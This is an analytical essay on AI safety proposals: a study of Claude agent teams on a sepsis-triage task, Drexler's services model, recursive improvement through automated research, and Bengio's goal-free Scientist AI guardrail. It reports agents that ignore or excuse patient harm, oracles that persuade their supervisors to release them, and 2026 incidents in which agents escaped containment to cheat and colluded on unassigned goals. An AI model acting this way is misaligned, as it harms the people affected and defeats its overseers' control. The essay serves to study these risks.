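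The agents had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, even with no false alarms, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

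Teams often chose worse than a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to trade off misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one task therefore doesn't show that a team will be safe on another.

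The researchers blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they saw that it missed patients, they were more likely to ignore this, excuse it or call it someone else's job. Averaged across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. In the news task, these behaviours explained much less of the difference.

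Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole program and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This worked in the worst runs of the sepsis task as well as on average. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the tasks forced a sacrifice that real projects can sometimes avoid.

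This is a problem for any design that relies on narrow tasks. Drexler wanted services that stick to their assigned jobs, but the agents here did that and let hypothetical patients die. The remedy was to give one agent a much wider job, which brings back a mild version of the overseer that Ngo feared. A hospital could give that role to a person instead, but that person would have to understand the whole system and have time to test it.

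### Improvement through the research process

Suleyman describes self-improvement as something a dangerous AI would do to itself. Drexler thought this was the wrong picture. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing a training method, running an experiment or testing a new model. Each improvement speeds up the work that leads to the next, so improvement is recursive even though no system has to rewrite itself. Drexler compared this process to today's research community, where loosely connected groups improve the whole technology.

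Drexler distinguished three roles for people in research. Participants do some of the work themselves and can slow it down, guides set the goals and judge the results, and monitors watch for danger and step in. He argued that people could guide and monitor basic research without participating in it, so it could run at full speed without becoming less safe. Products that affect the outside world would need closer human involvement.

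Monitoring is the weak point, because a monitor has to understand each change before later changes build on it, and Drexler explicitly left open what kinds of misbehaviour monitors should look for. His distinction between research and the outside world has also become less clear. An agent that does research at an AI company may have access to the company's code and computers, so it could do harm before anyone releases a product.

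Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, infers that coding agents alone have made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*. Code is only part of research, and a laboratory whose researchers are twice as productive doesn't necessarily advance twice as fast, because it may still have to wait for computing power.

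More striking evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text now typically rises by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before.

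These data can't show that AI has started to speed up its own development. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commentator gw offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), adds that two broader indexes of capability show no matching break. The timing fits gw's account well. Even so, Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

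A ban on models that rewrite themselves would not prevent most of this. A model can write its successor's training code, produce practice problems for it and grade its answers without changing itself. Suleyman's "hill-climbing machine", an organisation that improves cycle after cycle, is closer to Drexler's picture than to a single AI redesigning itself, so a limit on self-improvement would have to apply to the company.

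Pachocki has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they have reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

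Laboratories that reached the limit could therefore focus more on reinforcement learning, or use the wait to find better training methods. A company could close part of this gap by barring each new model from work on its successor until people outside the research team had tested it. That would bring people back into Drexler's loop at one point, and the company would have to accept the delay.

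## Scientist AI: can a system without goals stay that way?

Drexler worried that connected services could start to behave like an agent even if nobody designed them to. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to prevent this by building a very capable system without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the design that February, nine months before Suleyman's essay.

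### Knowledge without goals

Bengio and his colleagues divide agency into three parts. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a brilliant person with locked-in syndrome, for example, has almost none. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, such as a chess program's preference for winning over losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its developers penalized mistakes about one category twice as heavily as others.

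Bengio and his co-authors argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has knowledge, goals and the ability to act, so removing any one of them should prevent most losses of control. A chess program is safe because it has so little knowledge, and Karnofsky's tool is safe because it can't act. No limit would be placed on Scientist AI's knowledge, but it would have no goals, and as a second precaution it could do nothing except answer questions with probabilities.

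The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories, written as statements about causes and effects, to explain the data. An inference machine then uses the theories to answer questions. Inference is usually much harder. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. The world model can also generate practice examples for the inference machine, much as AlphaGo learned from games against itself.

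An ordinary language model learns to continue a text as its author would, and may pick up the author's motives. Scientist AI would instead have to explain why the author wrote the text. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the training data would record only that the website said so. The system would separately estimate the probability that the Earth is flat.

Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for Scientist AI. It could help researchers form hypotheses and choose the experiments that would best distinguish between them. It could serve as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions. It could also help people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible, since they would be unwise to trust an agent's advice on that question.

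### How the guardrail calculates risk

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. If T is a theory, D the data, X a question with its context and Y a possible answer, then:

```
P(T | D)     ∝  P(T) × P(D | T)
P(Y | X, D)  =  sum over all T of  P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)
```

The first line gives each theory a weight proportional to its prior probability times the probability the theory assigns to the data. The prior halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down, so it favours simple theories. The second line averages the theories' predictions using these weights.

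Suppose a hospital's agent proposes a new drug for a patient. On one theory the liver breaks the drug down, and the chance of serious harm is 0.001. On the other it builds up in the heart, and the chance is 0.3. The theories are equally simple, but the data so far are nine times as probable under the first, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The average is:

```
0.9 × 0.001  +  0.1 × 0.3  =  0.0309
```

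If the hospital blocks anything above 0.01, the guardrail stops the drug. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would have estimated 0.001 and allowed it.

More evidence can reverse the decision. Suppose a laboratory gives the drug to ten animals and all ten stay healthy. If both theories apply equally to these animals, the probability of that result is 0.99 under the first and 0.028 under the second. The second theory's weight falls to about 0.003 and the average risk to about 0.002, so the guardrail now allows the drug.

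### What can be proved

The average can still be badly wrong. If the drug does build up in the heart, the patient's risk is 0.3, almost ten times the guardrail's estimate. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for an upper limit on the true risk. Their first method multiplies each theory's weight by its chance of harm, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product. Before the animal tests, the products are 0.0009 and 0.03, so the method uses the second theory and gives a risk of 0.3.

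They proved that, after enough data, the theory chosen this way never gives a lower risk than the true theory. The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that no two theories are equivalent, and that the observations are independent samples from one unchanging source. It doesn't establish how much data is enough. An agent breaks the last assumption, because its actions affect what it observes next.

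A second result does not require independent samples. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. It then reports the highest risk given by any theory it kept. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the reported risk is never lower than the true risk. But nobody knows the true theory's prior. If it were one in a million, 95% confidence would require an α below 0.00000005, so a theory with almost no support could block an action.

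The researchers also tested their guardrails in a small simulated game. An agent chose up to 25 times among ten options with unknown rewards, and any reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the game. Across 10,000 games, a very small α prevented most explosions but blocked nearly every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. The simple average worked well with a strict threshold but badly with a loose one.

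Even a guardrail that was given the true theory often failed at a threshold of 0.1. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. At 1% per action, it is still 22%. Limiting the risk of each action therefore doesn't limit the total risk unless someone also limits the number of actions.

### Could training produce a goal anyway?

Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Accurate prediction might be such a goal, since a predictor could improve its score by making the world more predictable. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* with a training rule they call consequence invariance. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and it may not be rewarded or penalized for anything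 its answers cause. Its developers may not even choose between two versions by comparing the accuracy of their forecasts after release, though they may add later events to the data for a new training run.

A commercial developer would find this rule hard to keep. If it sold several versions and kept the one customers liked best, it would be selecting predictors by their effects on people.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised a different possibility in 2019. Training might produce a network that pursues a goal of its own, even though nobody rewarded that goal. Bengio's team answers with a theorem:

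```
chance that training produces a dangerous predictor  ≤  C × R
```

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

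The theorem is simple algebra, so its usefulness depends on whether R and C are small, and nobody can calculate either in practice. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't collect a large sample of accurate ones and count how many are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say tests could refute a claim that R is small but couldn't confirm it.

They do give a reason to expect a small R. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only by wrongly approving 100 replies to each of them. If each error had an independent chance of 0.01, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the objection is that the errors might not be independent, since a single hidden goal could cause all of them. The remaining argument is that training never rewards such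 a goal and so doesn't push the system towards it. That is a good reason to prefer this kind of training to rewarding a system for results, but it doesn't measure the risk.

Paul Christiano has pointed out that some theories might fit the data and also contain a hidden agenda. The 2025 paper argues that such an agenda makes a theory longer, and ten extra bits cut its prior by a factor of 1,024. Christiano and colleagues also asked how to tell whether a model's answers reflect what it has learned. The 2026 paper claims only a partial solution. The system would have to reason in sentences that people can check, but its network might also contain knowledge that never appears in those sentences.

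### Forecasts that change the outcome

A system without goals can still influence people. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke warned that a skilled question-answering AI might talk its controllers into giving it more power. In informal games where one person played the AI and another the supervisor, the supervisor let the AI out surprisingly often. One remedy they proposed was to let the AI choose only from a short list of safe answers. A bare probability is similarly limited, but Scientist AI would also explain its answers, which leaves much more room for persuasion.

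Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied predictions that change what they predict. Suppose a forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of failing would start a panic that made failure 90% likely, while a forecast of 5% would keep customers calm and make failure only 5% likely. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a system with a hidden preference could choose the one that led to the outcome it preferred.

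Bengio's 2025 paper suggests asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That removes the forecast's own influence from the prediction, but the forecast may be wrong once people do see it. In the 2026 version, separate software chooses between accurate forecasts using published rules, such as preferring the less harmful one. People can inspect those rules, but someone still has to write them.

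### Defining harm and approximating the average

Yudkowsky's example of a plan that overwrites everyone's music is a problem for the guardrail too, because the guardrail can only estimate the chance of a harm that someone has described. Bengio responds by describing harm in ordinary language and letting the system consider several readings. If "serious harm" might or might not include permanent hearing loss, the guardrail can block a drug that is dangerous under at least one of those readings. This helps with ambiguity, but not with a harm that nobody thought to mention. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a definition able to withstand a determined optimiser would arguably already solve the alignment problem. It accepts a less robust definition because the predictor isn't trying to get around it, although an agent supervised by the guardrail might be.

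The average is also impossible to calculate exactly because there are far too many theories, so a neural network would have to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues listed this among their open problems in 2024, along with the danger that an agent learns to exploit errors in the estimate. The network might miss an important theory. If it missed the theory about the heart, it would report a risk of 0.001 and approve the drug.

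They answer that more computing power brings the approximation closer to the right value, and that the guardrail can be stricter when its estimate is uncertain. The first point is an advantage over agents, which may become more dangerous as they become more capable. But it describes the long run, and being stricter under uncertainty protects only against errors the system can detect.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

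Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, as Tallinn described for Karnofsky's tool, or ask it how to build a weapon. They would have a second copy of the system check each question and answer and block the dangerous ones. They add that technical measures can't be enough without security, laws and treaties. Scientist AI's lack of goals protects people from the system but doesn't stop users from misusing it, since a thief who copied the predictor could leave out the second copy.

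### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to develop Scientist AI. In January 2026, he told Fortune that he was now "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible.

LawZero's main results so far are theoretical. It released the safety case in July 2026. Its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the case rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. The safety case doesn't cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The process for turning ordinary text into records of who said what exists only as a list of requirements.

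LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, though these did not test Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could often answer perfectly. Developers use one of the types of disturbance they tested in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to detect that it is being trained, which matters for any safety test.

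No large-scale test of Scientist AI has been published. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, which it will need to train and evaluate the core components at scale. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for agents such as Claude and Gemini, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

According to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. LawZero therefore has to keep up with the largest companies, but its safety case rules out the shortcut of starting from an existing language model. Under the 2025 plan, a guardrail could be made from such a model in the short term, but with weaker assurances.

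### A guardrail for Suleyman's systems

Bengio limits an AI's goals but not its knowledge, while Suleyman limits its field of work and autonomy and, under the Code of Conduct, relies on models that have learned to obey. The 2025 paper says that a narrow agent might be safe if its abilities were limited enough, although several such agents might collude. It appeared before Suleyman's essay, so it doesn't apply this to his proposal.

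Hidden goals are a greater worry for Suleyman's systems, because Microsoft trains models by rewarding results, which consequence invariance rules out. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and worked together towards goals that nobody had given them. Suleyman's systems also face the problem of defining harm, since a model has to interpret the Code's red lines.

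Forecasts can also change outcomes in medicine. If a system predicts that a patient will die, the doctors may stop treatment and make the prediction come true. A domain limit would at least keep such effects within medicine, but it would do little for a companion that advises people on everything. Microsoft's systems could also be misused, and because they are already agents, nobody would have to convert them first. A truly narrow model would be less useful to someone who stole it. Only the difficulty of calculating the average has no counterpart in Suleyman's proposal, because he offers no mathematical guarantee that an approximation could weaken.

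A Scientist AI guardrail could supply some of the enforcement that Suleyman's proposal lacks. A password can keep a hospital's AI agent out of the payroll system, but it can't block harmful drug orders while allowing good ones. The guardrail could also make human approval practical. If an agent makes 10,000 proposals a day and the guardrail flags 2% of them, one person could review all 200 in a day at two minutes each.

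The other 9,800 would go through unread. If each had a risk just below 0.01, about 98 of them would cause harm every day. To expect no more than one harmful action a year, the hospital would need a threshold of about one in 3.6 million. The guardrail would then have to estimate tiny probabilities, and a small approximation error could matter a great deal. It would also block the drug in the example even if the reassuring theory were certain, since 0.001 is far above that threshold. The 2026 paper assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, but in a hospital a patient may die without the drug.

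The guardrail would help least with self-improvement. Code that an agent writes for its successor might do no harm for months, so the guardrail would have to predict the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet and may be more capable than the guardrail. A company that improves its agents every few months would have to improve the guardrail before each upgrade.

The guardrail only estimates risk, so other software must enforce its decisions. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls. Someone must also control the threshold. If a hospital under pressure raised it from 0.01 to 0.05, the guardrail would approve the drug at its original estimated risk of 0.0309, before any animal testing.
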